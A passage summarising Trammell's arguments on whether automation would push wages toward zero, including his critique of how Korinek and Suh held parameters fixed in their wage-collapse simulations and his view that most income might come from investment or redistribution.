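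Wages can also fall because capital moves away from workers. Suppose some capital helps workers, as a truck helps a driver, and some works by itself. If the kind that works by itself improves much faster, investors move their money into it until workers have only the most essential tools, and wages fall towards zero. If both kinds improve equally fast, wages rise. Trammell considers this mechanism important but takes no position on which outcome is likelier.

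Korinek and Suh, whose simulations include a collapse in wages, also calculated that wages would settle at a low level if capital became a perfect substitute for labour and nothing else changed. Trammell objects that "nothing else changed" has no single meaning. Korinek and Suh fitted a formula with two adjustable numbers to today's economy, one for how easily capital replaces labour and one for capital's weight, then raised the first to its limit and held the second fixed. Holding a different combination of the two fixed would be just as reasonable and could give almost any wage. Trammell reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular justification for the choice. The objection removes one reason to expect low wages but doesn't show that wages would be high.

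Even a high wage would be a small part of total income. Trammell guesses that most people would eventually live on investment returns or redistribution. Governments now limit taxes on high earners partly because heavy taxes discourage work, and Trammell notes that this reason would disappear if robots did the work.
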